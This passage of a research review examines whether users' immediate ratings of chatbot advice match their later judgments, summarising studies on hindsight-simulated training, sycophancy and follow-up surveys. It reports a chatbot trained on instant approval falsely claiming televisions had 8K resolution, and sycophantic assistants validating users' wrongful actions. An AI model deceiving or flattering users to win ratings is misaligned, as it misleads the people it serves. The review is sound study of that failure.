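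Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. If it claims that the cheapest one has 8K resolution and she is 90% sure it is true, her foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so she buys it. The world model assigns zero probability to the television having 8K resolution, so the hindsight value is −1. The lie raises the foresight value by 0.8 and lowers the hindsight value by 1.

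A chatbot trained to raise the foresight value can therefore succeed by changing what customers believe, while one trained to raise the hindsight value can succeed only by changing what they do, because nothing it writes can change *P*. Liang and colleagues argue that this limit holds even if the world model is inaccurate, because the chatbot cannot make the inaccuracies worse.

This is true, but the chatbot could still learn to exploit the inaccuracies. Suppose a world model predicts that private talks with managers have a 90% chance of success when the real figure is 50%, and correctly predicts a 70% chance for waiting. A chatbot trained on these predictions would learn to recommend talks to people like Ruth, without needing to deceive them. Hindsight from a simulation removes the reward for misleading the user, but the simulation's accuracy still limits the quality of the advice.

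Liang and colleagues also show mathematically how much a short period of hindsight can miss. They assume that the weight given to consequences shrinks by a factor γ each period, and that there is a limit to how good or bad the consequences in any one period can be. After *n* periods, the consequences still to come can account for at most a fraction γⁿ of the largest possible difference between two assistants. If γ is 0.9 per week, that fraction is 66% after four weeks and 12% after twenty. These are worst cases. Buyers can check the resolution of most televisions on the first day, but a follow-up survey a month after a change of career could miss most of what matters.

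### Training on simulated outcomes

Making real people live with bad advice in order to collect better ratings would be slow and often unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They also simulate the customers. The training works like this:

1. The program draws a type of product, three options and a requirement for the customer.
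2. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer. It questions the shop's chatbot and then buys one of the options or nothing.
3. The same large model, now acting as the world model, supplies the outcome, such as whether the purchased television has 8K resolution.
4. The simulated customer compares its experiences with two shops' chatbots and picks the one whose service it found more satisfactory.
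5. A training algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to reply in the ways that customers picked.

The comparison method, which stands in for ordinary RLHF, leaves out the third step, so the customer judges the service before learning anything about the product. Each version used 10,000 comparisons to train small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The table shows Llama-2-7B's results in the shop after training with a reward model. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

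| Training | Customer satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight from the large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight from the small chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the first chatbot were almost perfectly satisfied, although they would have been much better off buying nothing. One conversation shows how the chatbot satisfied them. It told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, whereas the hindsight-trained chatbot said that none of the options met the requirement.

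The simulated customers had instructions to give the top rating only for clear, accurate and highly helpful information. They still gave the misleading chatbot mostly top ratings because they couldn't check its accuracy. Asking users to reward honesty will not help much if they can't tell when a chatbot is misleading them.

The training algorithm also mattered. Liang and colleagues tried a second one, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons without a reward model. With immediate judgments, true utility fell to −0.51, compared with −0.71 under the first algorithm. The first algorithm may have done worse because it keeps generating new replies and so has more chances to produce ones that please customers, but an experiment with a few small models isn't enough to confirm this.

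The last row of the table gives some support to the claim about inaccurate world models, since the small model predicted outcomes less accurately and still turned true utility positive. But predicting an outcome in this shop mostly means working out whether a product has a feature. Predicting how Ruth's manager will take criticism is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages would need more elaborate simulations. They found the same pattern with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses, but these settings have the same design as the shop, with three options and a list of features for each.

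The effects also reached beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up answers, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate judgments 0.43 and the hindsight-trained version 0.50. A test of sycophancy measured how often the model changed its answer when the user's stated preference changed. The original did so 68.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the version trained on immediate judgments and 66.7% for the hindsight-trained version. These differences in sycophancy are small, so training a chatbot to be truthful about products probably does little to stop it from siding with users in personal disputes.

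### Shoppers who learned what they had bought

Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people in the United States, using ten shopping scenarios. For each scenario, they randomly assigned ten people to a chatbot trained on immediate judgments and ten to a chatbot trained on judgments made in hindsight. Both were versions of Llama-3-8B.

Each participant saw three products with hidden features and received a requirement. They could ask the chatbot about the required feature or the price, and it answered with pre-generated replies. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers call the rate of returns the regret rate.

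| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returns) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The second row shows a gap of more than a point between the chatbots, but a developer who saw only the first row would conclude that they were about equally good. Being asked twice can't explain the fall from 3.74 to 2.65, because people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot were also asked twice and their average barely changed.

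The ratings also fell unevenly. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate judgments, the standard deviation rose from 0.94 to 1.55 once they knew the outcome. This suggests that some ratings fell sharply while others stayed high, as one would expect if only some buyers had received a suitable product.

This experiment supports misprediction over present bias as the explanation for a gap between early and late judgments. Participants had no angry evening to get through and little to gain from a pleasant reply, so present bias could explain little of the gap. But they were wrong about a fact rather than about their future feelings.

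In the same experiment, higher immediate ratings went with higher true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot (*p* = 0.0005). Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship among those who used the other chatbot (*p* = 0.47). If the tests used all 100 people in each group, these results correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.07. The same question, put to similar people, was a modest guide to the quality of a decision with the first chatbot and nearly useless with the second. A developer who checks that ratings are informative may therefore need to check again after training on them.

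The regret rate is an imperfect measure of regret because it is based on returns. Someone who returns an unsuitable television probably does wish she had decided differently, but returns cost nothing in this experiment, so a buyer might make one without feeling much regret. The rate also misses people who decided against buying and later wished they had bought, since they had nothing to return.

People who bought nothing also received no new information before their second rating, so they never found out if a chatbot had wrongly told them that no product was suitable. Buyers learned only whether their own purchase met the requirement. In one of the simulated conversations, a hindsight-trained chatbot told a customer that only the $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, when one for $770 had them too. She bought the more expensive one, which gave her a true utility of 770/950, or 0.81. A buyer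 in the human experiment who made the same purchase would have learned that her dishwasher had adjustable racks, so she would have had no reason to lower her rating.

Outcome bias, a standard objection to ratings made in hindsight, matters less here than it would for Ruth. The chatbot could look up the features, so a false claim was its own mistake rather than bad luck. An assistant can't check most advice this way. For example, it can't look up whether a private talk with a particular manager will work.

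The experiment was also short. The median participant finished in under five minutes, so nobody had time to get used to a disappointing purchase or find a new fault in a good one. The researchers also assigned the preferences. A real customer might decide after a month that she didn't need 8K resolution, but a participant who was told to require it could hardly change her mind. These limits may have made ratings fall more than they would after real purchases. But nobody lost $1,000, which might have made them fall less. Researchers would need to follow real decisions for weeks to learn which effect is stronger.

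The chatbots were small and already dated when Liang and colleagues published the work in a July 2026 conference volume. Larger models make fewer factual mistakes but can be more persuasive when they mislead. The experiment therefore shows that training on immediate judgments can produce a chatbot that people turn against within minutes, but it gives little evidence about how often this happens with current assistants.

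Simulated customers supplied all the training judgments, so the results depend on how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones. Separately, 30 people in each of ten scenarios dealt with two shops and said which they preferred. The simulated customer agreed with the majority in all ten scenarios. This is reassuring, but a simulation that matched the majority only three quarters of the time would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. We also can't learn anything about the people who disagreed with the majority from this result.

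### Regret about a decision and trust in the adviser

Stachowicz and Idzikowska studied regret more directly, but in imagined situations. Their 212 participants in Poland read three stories about buying plane tickets, a winter jacket and shares. Each story included advice from either an AI algorithm or a human expert, and each ended badly.

In the ticket story, the adviser suggests waiting because prices may fall. Some participants read that they had waited and the fare had risen from 542 to 778 zlotys. Others read that they had ignored the advice and paid 778 zlotys, after which the fare fell to 542. Participants then rated on five-point scales how much they would regret the choice, how disappointed they would be, and whether they would take this adviser's advice next time.

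Average regret was about 4.0 whether people had imagined following the advice or rejecting it. But their willingness to take the adviser's advice again was 1.95 after following it and 3.75 after rejecting it. As in Ruth's case, a person can regret a decision and still think well of the advice. A company that used regret to measure its assistant's quality would count it as a failure of the assistant when a user wished she had followed its advice.

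The experiment can't show that following advice makes people turn against the adviser. In every story, the advice was wrong if the participant had followed it and right if the participant had rejected it. The large difference in willingness may simply mean that people prefer advisers who turn out to be right. Stachowicz and Idzikowska point out that separating the two effects would require stories in which people followed good advice or rejected bad advice.

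Contrary to the study's prediction, participants did not regret following a human expert's bad advice more than an algorithm's. Average regret was 3.96 for the expert and 4.10 for the algorithm, a difference that could easily be chance. Overall, participants were somewhat more willing to use the expert again (3.00 compared with 2.71), but this difference was not significant after they had followed bad advice.

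These results deserve caution. Participants' answers to the two regret questions were poorly consistent with each other, as were their answers to the two disappointment questions (Cronbach's alpha was between 0.26 and 0.51, depending on the story). The researchers also excluded 154 of the 366 participants, for reasons such as failing a check question or not finishing. The adviser in the stories gave a single prediction, so it had no chance to win people over through conversation. Because participants never rated the advice before learning the outcome, the experiment doesn't measure how far their opinion of it fell.

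### Ratings of a sycophantic adviser

Conlon and Schwardmann collected immediate ratings as well as real choices. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 people in the United States ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30. In one, participants had $3 and could send some of it to a stranger. The experimenters would double the amount sent, but there was a 10% chance that it would be lost.

Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chatted for up to four minutes with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, and for others they decided without a chat. Some chatbots had baseline instructions that imitated ordinary consumer chatbots, and others were also told to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. After deciding, participants rated how useful and enjoyable the chat had been and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again.

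Even the baseline chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Yet the baseline chatbot moved people towards the middle. Without a chat, the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and with the baseline chatbot they were 0.81 apart. With the more sycophantic version they were about 1.00 apart, hardly different from having no chat. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that both versions would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

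This is probably because a flattering adviser can still mention something the user overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. An assistant could take Ruth's side for three paragraphs and still help her by asking in the fourth whether her name was on the analysis.

Participants did not rate the more sycophantic version higher either. On a five-point scale, they found it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but in Liang and colleagues' simulations, optimising for immediate approval produced a chatbot that seriously harmed customers.

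Differences in design can explain why the two experiments seem to conflict. In the pretend shop, the chatbot controlled facts that customers couldn't see, and its training had rewarded it for whatever pleased them. Conlon and Schwardmann changed only a chatbot's instructions, and their participants had already read a description of the task and answered questions about it, so they could more easily notice that the chatbot had added little. Their experiment suggests that people don't want more flattery than consumer chatbots already provide, but it didn't test whether people would give higher ratings to a chatbot less sycophantic than the baseline.

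The more sycophantic version made participants more certain that they had chosen well, even though it appeared to reduce errors by less than the baseline did in tasks with a correct answer. Not every analysis found a significant difference in errors. A developer who treated this immediate certainty as a sign of good advice would therefore have preferred the version that seemed to help less, while one who used the usefulness ratings would have chosen the baseline.

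Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more damage where people's identity or self-image is at stake, and Ruth's quarrel with her manager is closer to that than a question about dividing $3. They also didn't collect a second rating after the results of a decision were known, and in most of the tasks without a correct answer, it is hard to judge from the choice alone whether moving towards the middle left someone better off. A follow-up would have particularly suited the task in which participants divided money between a savings account and an investment fund, because they were due to receive the fund's actual value a year later. At that point, a researcher could have asked whether they were still glad of the chatbot's advice.

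## Randomised trials that followed advice-takers for weeks

A shopper can check within a minute whether a television has 8K resolution, but Ruth has to wait until Thursday for the talk, and longer to see what her manager does about it. To find out what people like her think of advice after acting on it, researchers have to question them again later. A few randomised trials have done this, but none reports answers to the same question about the same advice from both before and after people acted.

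### Two to three weeks after one conversation

The trial closest to Ruth's case is the one by Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025, each participant chose to discuss health, careers or relationships, then answered 16 questions that helped them settle on a problem. One of the career questions was whether colleagues or a line manager treated them badly. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight of these, GPT-4o gave advice about the problem, under instructions that varied in three ways:

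- They either set out detailed safety rules, such as giving only evidence-based advice, or asked in a sentence or two for the user to be kept safe.
- They either asked for specific steps the user could take or allowed any kind of advice.
- They either included the participant's personal details and survey answers or left them out.

The ninth group was the control and chatted about hobbies. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution.

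| | Before the chat | Just after it | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood and well-being | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ratings of the advice, such as its value and safety | No | Yes | No |
| Intention to follow the advice | No | Yes | No |
| Whether they had followed it | No | No | Yes |
| Whether the advice they followed made them feel better | No | No | Yes |

The trial can therefore show how well-being changed, but not how anyone's opinion of the advice changed.

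At follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had received personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. This difference may reflect how many suggestions people received rather than how seriously they took them. In the hobby chats, about 40% of the chatbot's messages contained a suggestion, and the share was about 52 percentage points higher in the advice chats. People who received more suggestions had more chances to follow one, and the survey didn't distinguish followers by how many they had received. Within the advice groups, people were also more likely to report following advice after chats with a higher share of suggestions, although the researchers caution that this is only a correlation.

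Participants reported following advice about serious matters nearly as often as advice about minor ones. Luettgau and colleagues combined participants' ratings of how severe their problem was with a language model's ratings. Participants were most likely to report following advice about problems of intermediate severity. They were least likely to do so for problems they had rated very severe, but 62% still said they had followed the advice. A language model also judged how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main recommendation was. Participants followed high-stakes recommendations more than 60% of the time, and the stakes had no detectable effect on whether they followed the advice. Most of the problems were fairly ordinary, however, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as leaving a marriage.

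### What the first ratings predicted

Of the six ratings that Luettgau and colleagues used to predict whether participants followed the advice, only intention to follow it and surprise at it helped, and intention helped much more. For a participant with a 75% chance of following the advice, their estimates imply that one more point of intention would go with a chance of about 85%, and one more point of surprise with about 77%. Surprising advice may be more useful because the user hadn't thought of it, but the researchers didn't vary surprise experimentally, so other differences between the conversations could explain the link.

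The other four ratings covered how concrete and safe the advice seemed, and how valuable participants thought it would be to them and to other people. The researchers also asked how confident participants were in the advice and whether they would recommend the chatbot. Willingness to recommend is probably the closest of these measures to a thumbs-up, but the analysis of whether participants followed the advice did not include it.

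A language model also scored each conversation for sycophancy. The overall score did not predict whether people followed the advice, but in a later exploratory analysis of its components, people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that flattered them or seemed to seek their approval. If flattery does have this effect, it matters more than its effect on ratings would suggest, because it changes what people do. This evidence is tentative because the researchers examined the components only after the overall score had failed to predict behaviour, and people who invite flattery may also be more inclined to follow advice.

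Luettgau and colleagues report using participants' first ratings only to predict whether they followed the advice. If someone rated the advice highly, followed it and later thought it was a mistake, this analysis would count her first rating as a correct prediction. The most useful test of whether early ratings predict later opinions would compare the first ratings with participants' later answers about whether the advice had made them feel better.

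### Did the advice make people feel better?

When asked "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", people who had followed the advice scored higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, by 1.00 points in the advice groups and 0.98 in the hobby group. Average scores did not differ detectably between people who had received personal advice and people who had talked about hobbies.

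The one-point difference is hard to interpret because the question assumes the person followed some advice. People who had followed none still gave ratings, and a low rating from them might only mean that the question didn't apply. Many of those who had followed advice may have felt better because they had done something, whatever it was.

Few participants gave either of the two lowest ratings. Luettgau and colleagues mention this only in passing, as a probable reason why a statistical model designed for rating scales did not work. The small number of low ratings suggests that few people were strongly dissatisfied with how the advice affected their feelings. But people who talked about hobbies seem to have been about as satisfied, so the ratings are weak evidence that the advice solved people's personal problems.

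### Well-being at the two later dates

The researchers combined 90 questions, on subjects including depression, anxiety, sleep, work and social life, into a single well-being score. The paper's accounts of the chats' immediate effect seem to conflict. The abstract says that personal advice temporarily reduced well-being, but the discussion says that conversations temporarily boosted it.

The reduction is relative to the hobby group. Just after the chat, the change in well-being was 0.09 points lower in the advice groups than in that group. The boost is relative to how people felt before they started, and Luettgau and colleagues describe it most clearly for the hobby chats. Both could be true. For example, if well-being rose by 0.12 points after a chat about hobbies and by 0.03 after a chat about a problem, both chats would have raised it, but advice would still have lowered it relative to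 the hobby group.

By the follow-up two or three weeks later, average well-being was roughly back to where it began, and the difference between the groups had shrunk to 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. A researcher who measured well-being only on the first day would have concluded that people are better off talking about hobbies. Talking about a problem is probably less pleasant than talking about a hobby, but the unpleasantness seems to pass, as research on affective forecasting would suggest.

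The interval is narrow enough to make a large lasting benefit over hobby chats unlikely. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have felt without one. The score also changes slowly. Participants' scores on any two occasions correlated at 0.89 or higher, so people who were doing well before the chat were mostly still doing well weeks later. Advice could resolve Ruth's dispute with her manager but barely change a score that also covers her sleep and friendships.

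An average can also hide people who got much worse, so the researchers examined short questionnaires for depression and anxiety. Depending on the group and the measure, about 6–8% of participants moved into the range that suggests a clinical problem or had clearly worse symptoms. The rates were similar in every group, including the hobby group. Without a control group, these declines could easily have been blamed on the advice.

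### Followers who felt better

People who reported following personal advice improved more than people who didn't, but comparison with the hobby group shows why we can't conclude from this that the advice worked. The table gives differences in well-being change, so a positive number in the first two rows means that followers did better.

| Comparison | Just after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
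|---|---|---|
| Followers minus non-followers, personal advice | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Followers minus non-followers, hobby chat | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Personal advice minus hobby chat, all participants | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Followers gained slightly less in the advice groups than in the hobby group. They should have gained more if acting on personal advice had improved people's lives by solving their problems. However, the estimates for the hobby group are imprecise because it was much smaller.

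Acting on the advice could explain only the growth in the gap after the first day. This growth was nearly the same in the advice groups (0.06 points) and the hobby group (0.04 points).

Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have reported following advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. Or following almost any reasonable suggestion may do people good, whether it concerns a career or a hobby. The trial can't separate these explanations.

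Participants randomly assigned to a chatbot that had their personal information scored 0.05 points higher on well-being at follow-up than those whose chatbot didn't. When they followed the advice, they also rated it slightly higher for making them feel better. Their well-being was still no higher than that of the hobby group.

### No rate of regret

The trial did not establish how many people regretted following the chatbot's advice. None of the published questions was about whether participants wished they had decided differently. The well-being score and the question about feeling better don't measure this, because someone whose mood improved might still wish she had stayed in her old job.

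The sample was large enough to estimate how many people regretted following the advice. About 1,470 people completed both sessions and reported following personal advice. If 5% of them had said they regretted it, the margin of error would have been about 1 percentage point.

Even that figure might have been too low for ordinary chatbot use, because the researchers filtered out the worst advice. A second language model checked every reply, and the chatbot had to rewrite any that looked harmful. When the researchers reviewed the blocked replies by hand, they judged that 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message, and those participants might have had the most to regret.

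### One conversation with a sycophantic assistant

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly varied how far the chatbot took people's side, which Luettgau and colleagues did not do. However, each of their three experiments lasted only a single session. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was, but the models affirmed the person's actions 51% of the time on average.

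In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the person in one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. According to an earlier version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

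After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the quality of its replies 0.46 points higher and said they were more likely to use it again. The effects on how people judged the conflict were larger when the conflict was imagined. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

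People's ratings of an adviser were also a poor guide to how much the adviser influenced them. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply and half believed that an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted it less and rated its reply lower, but flattery changed their view of the conflict about as much as it did for the others. A user might therefore give a low rating to advice that has already persuaded them.

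Cheng and colleagues treat less willingness to make amends as a harm. This is reasonable for the imagined conflicts, where a crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong, but less clearly so for the real ones, where no outsider had established who was at fault. The critical chatbot gave disapproving responses to everybody, including people who had done nothing wrong, and may have led some of them to apologise needlessly.

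The experiments also had no neutral chatbot because, the researchers explain, people often took attempts at neutral replies as agreement. Without one, we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Someone may prefer a chatbot that agrees with her to one that condemns her without particularly liking flattery.

Participants answered everything in one session, so nobody knows whether they later changed their minds about the chatbot or made up with the other person. At the end of the live experiment, the researchers revealed that they had decided in advance which side the chatbot would take. This was honest, but it would have spoiled a later survey, because participants who had just learned that the chatbot would have agreed with anything could hardly judge its advice like ordinary users who never found out. Researchers who want a later opinion have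 to delay this explanation, which leaves some people with misleading advice for longer.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes a longer trial that included a neutral assistant. In early 2026, the researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. For the neutral version, the model wrote a reply and a second pass removed any validating language.

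Participants with an assistant had 12 conversations, four a week, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 topics, which the researchers had designed around possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Uncritical support was therefore more likely to do harm than in an average chat.

People rated the conversation after each session. Compared with people who had the neutral assistant, those with the sycophantic one felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and intended more strongly to act on the advice. They were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral assistant, but more certain than those with the challenging one.

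This advantage lasted all three weeks. People felt increasingly understood, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic assistant, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. The other session ratings stayed level or fell slightly. Bad flattering advice in the first week might not have lowered ratings much by the third, because people rated their latest conversation, usually on a new topic, rather than the earlier advice. Some may also have ignored the advice, or followed it and seen no consequences yet.

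The weekly surveys also asked what participants had done because of the advice, but the main article reports only their intentions. Stronger intentions probably led to more action, because intention predicted following advice in the UK trial. This matters because participants were most inclined to act on the sycophantic assistant's advice, which an analysis of the conversations found to be more self-focused and less considerate of other people than the other two assistants' advice.

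The sycophantic assistant got higher ratings after each session, but its users were less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others. The researchers' explanation is that an assistant that always understands makes friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. Users of the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points less understood by the AI than by other people. For users of the sycophantic assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

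The drop in satisfaction deserves some caution because it is small and the researchers classed it as exploratory, although they had planned to measure it. The trial found a clear difference between the sycophantic and neutral assistants in only one of its four main outcomes, the shift towards asking the AI for advice. It found no clear difference in feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, or rating oneself above average. The comparison with the neutral assistant also can't show by itself whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it. Participants with no assistant answered only the first and last surveys, so their answers can't show what happened week by week.

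Lower satisfaction with one's friends also doesn't measure what a participant thought of the advice. She could feel less satisfied with her friends and still say, if asked, that the assistant had given her excellent advice, perhaps especially if she never connected the two.

Ruth might also be less likely to hear a second opinion. In a separate experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral assistant, then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. If Ruth doesn't call her sister because she already feels understood by the assistant, she loses a chance to hear that she was partly to blame, and her opinion of the assistant may stay high as a result.

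Attrition probably did not create these differences. About 16% of participants with an assistant missed at least one of the 12 sessions, and the rates were similar for all three versions. Participants earned a $10 bonus for completing every session, so some may have kept talking to an assistant they would have abandoned outside the study.

### Which assistant people choose

The same researchers asked 500 other people to try all three assistants, unlabelled, in three-turn conversations and say which they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance.

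Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than anyone else to say that their assistant gave the most useful advice, so a developer who counted each choice as a vote for better advice would have misread many of them. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it was the most objective. But the question was about continuing a conversation, and it is sensible to want to talk to whoever understands you best.

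In another experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an assistant and then rated the support they had received. The sycophantic assistant scored higher than the neutral one for making people feel cared for and valued and for giving them certainty, but there was no clear difference for practical advice or new perspectives. If Ruth is asked on Monday whether the conversation was helpful, she may be thinking of any of these kinds of support, but only some of them will help her in the manager's office.

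The preference for sycophancy seems to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's finding, but their baseline chatbot already leaned towards the user's side, whereas the neutral assistant here had its validating language removed. Both results would make sense if people like about as much affirmation as consumer chatbots already give and gain little from more.

The neutral comparison also casts some doubt on how much of the harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from flattery. In a further study of 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant about a personal conflict did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different things, so the results don't directly conflict. Still, part of the effect they found may have come from a critical chatbot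 making people more apologetic.

### Five days of relationship advice

A more recent trial is shorter but includes a question about regret. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied how personalisation affects users. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of the user's earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a long survey in another, and no personal information in a third.

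In all three groups, people found the chatbot more useful and more competent as the days passed, felt closer to it and said they were more likely to accept and act on its suggestions. Usefulness ratings rose by an average of about 0.14 points per session. Ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increases to repeated exposure, because ratings rose about as much with personalisation as without it.

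Participants rated the chatbot again after more conversations, rather than looking back at what it had told them on the first day, so the rising ratings don't show growing endorsement of that advice. Someone might find an assistant more useful by Friday because she has learned how to question it, while still thinking Monday's advice was poor. The analysis also included only people who completed all five sessions. About 10% of those who started did not, and anyone who gave up because the advice was bad would be among them.

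After the first session, both personalised groups reported less willingness to take the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation, though the differences had narrowed considerably by the last session. This seems to conflict with the UK trial, in which people followed advice slightly more often when the chatbot had personal information about them. However, the UK participants reported weeks later what they had done, whereas these participants reported their willingness straight after a chat. Personal information also can't explain the lower willingness on the first day in the group whose chatbot relied on past conversations, because there had not been any yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's instructions on how to personalise its replies may be responsible.

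By the end of the trial, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking people fell in the group without personalisation and in the group whose chatbot remembered past conversations. Comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same in the group whose chatbot used a survey-based profile. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how these feelings would have changed without one.

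After the final session, the researchers asked participants how much they regretted the information they had shared or the decisions they had made during the study. Average regret was 0.14 points higher with the survey-based profile than without personalisation, and 0.08 points higher with remembered conversations. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers were mainly interested in regret about disclosure, but someone could regret telling a chatbot about their manager and still be glad they followed its advice.

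## Follow-ups, conversation records and surveys from everyday use

In the trials, researchers chose the chatbot, limited the topics and set the date of any follow-up survey. In everyday use, people like Ruth ask for advice when they need it, and researchers have to find out afterwards how it turned out. The most direct attempt to find out is BITE, a browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built.

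### How BITE works

The researchers illustrate BITE with a fictional graduate student, Alice, who asks ChatGPT for affordable places to visit in the summer. BITE runs in the Chrome browser and can read conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It passes each conversation to a copy of Llama, Meta's language model, to check whether it fits one of nine topics: shopping, careers, travel, homework, email drafting, relationships, restaurants, fitness and productivity. The researchers picked topics in which a reply might shape a later decision, and BITE ignores conversations about anything else. In a test on 200 sample conversations, Llama chose the right category 77% of the time, so BITE probably missed some relevant conversations and included some irrelevant ones.

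When Alice finishes her chat, a small window opens for her in-the-moment rating. She can score the reply from 1 to 5 for how helpful, accurate, relevant, trustworthy, easy to follow and harmful it was, or close the window without answering.

Alice then compares booking sites and buys a ticket. When she opens the confirmation email in Gmail, BITE also classifies the email. If the email is also about travel and shares enough words with the chat, a second window opens. It shows her what she asked and what ChatGPT replied, followed by questions about whether the conversation influenced her decision and whether she would now rate it differently.

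The second window also asks about her browsing. Since the chat, BITE has kept a list of the sites Alice visited, with times and page titles, on her own computer. It now shows her the period between the chat and the email, and she can share the relevant sites from that period or refuse. She now knows what she would be revealing, which she couldn't have known when she installed the extension. Each permission covers a single event, so she can share her hotel searches but withhold whatever she looked up after a chat about her boyfriend. Three of the study's eight participants wanted finer control, such as approving web addresses one at a time.

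The email doesn't prove that Alice followed ChatGPT's advice. An airline's advertisement for one of the cities might open the second window even if she had decided to stay at home, or she might have booked a trip that her sister recommended. Asking whether the chat influenced her helps, but she may not know. Gebreegziabher and colleagues therefore treat the email only as a sign that it may be a good time to ask. BITE also misses some actions, including any booking whose confirmation Alice reads on her phone. Users always have time to reflect before giving the second rating, but they haven't always acted by then.

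### How eight people's ratings changed

The eight people who used BITE for two weeks were all under 35, and five were students. The researchers recruited them through social media. Participants gave both ratings for 71 of the 182 conversations, on average 44 hours apart.

| Rating | Times it rose | Times it fell | Average change | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | Above 0.1 |
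| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | Above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

On average, participants rated the replies worse in every respect the second time, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.045). If trust had not really changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4.5% of the time. But five independent tests will produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time even when nothing has changed. The result for trust is therefore suggestive at best, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

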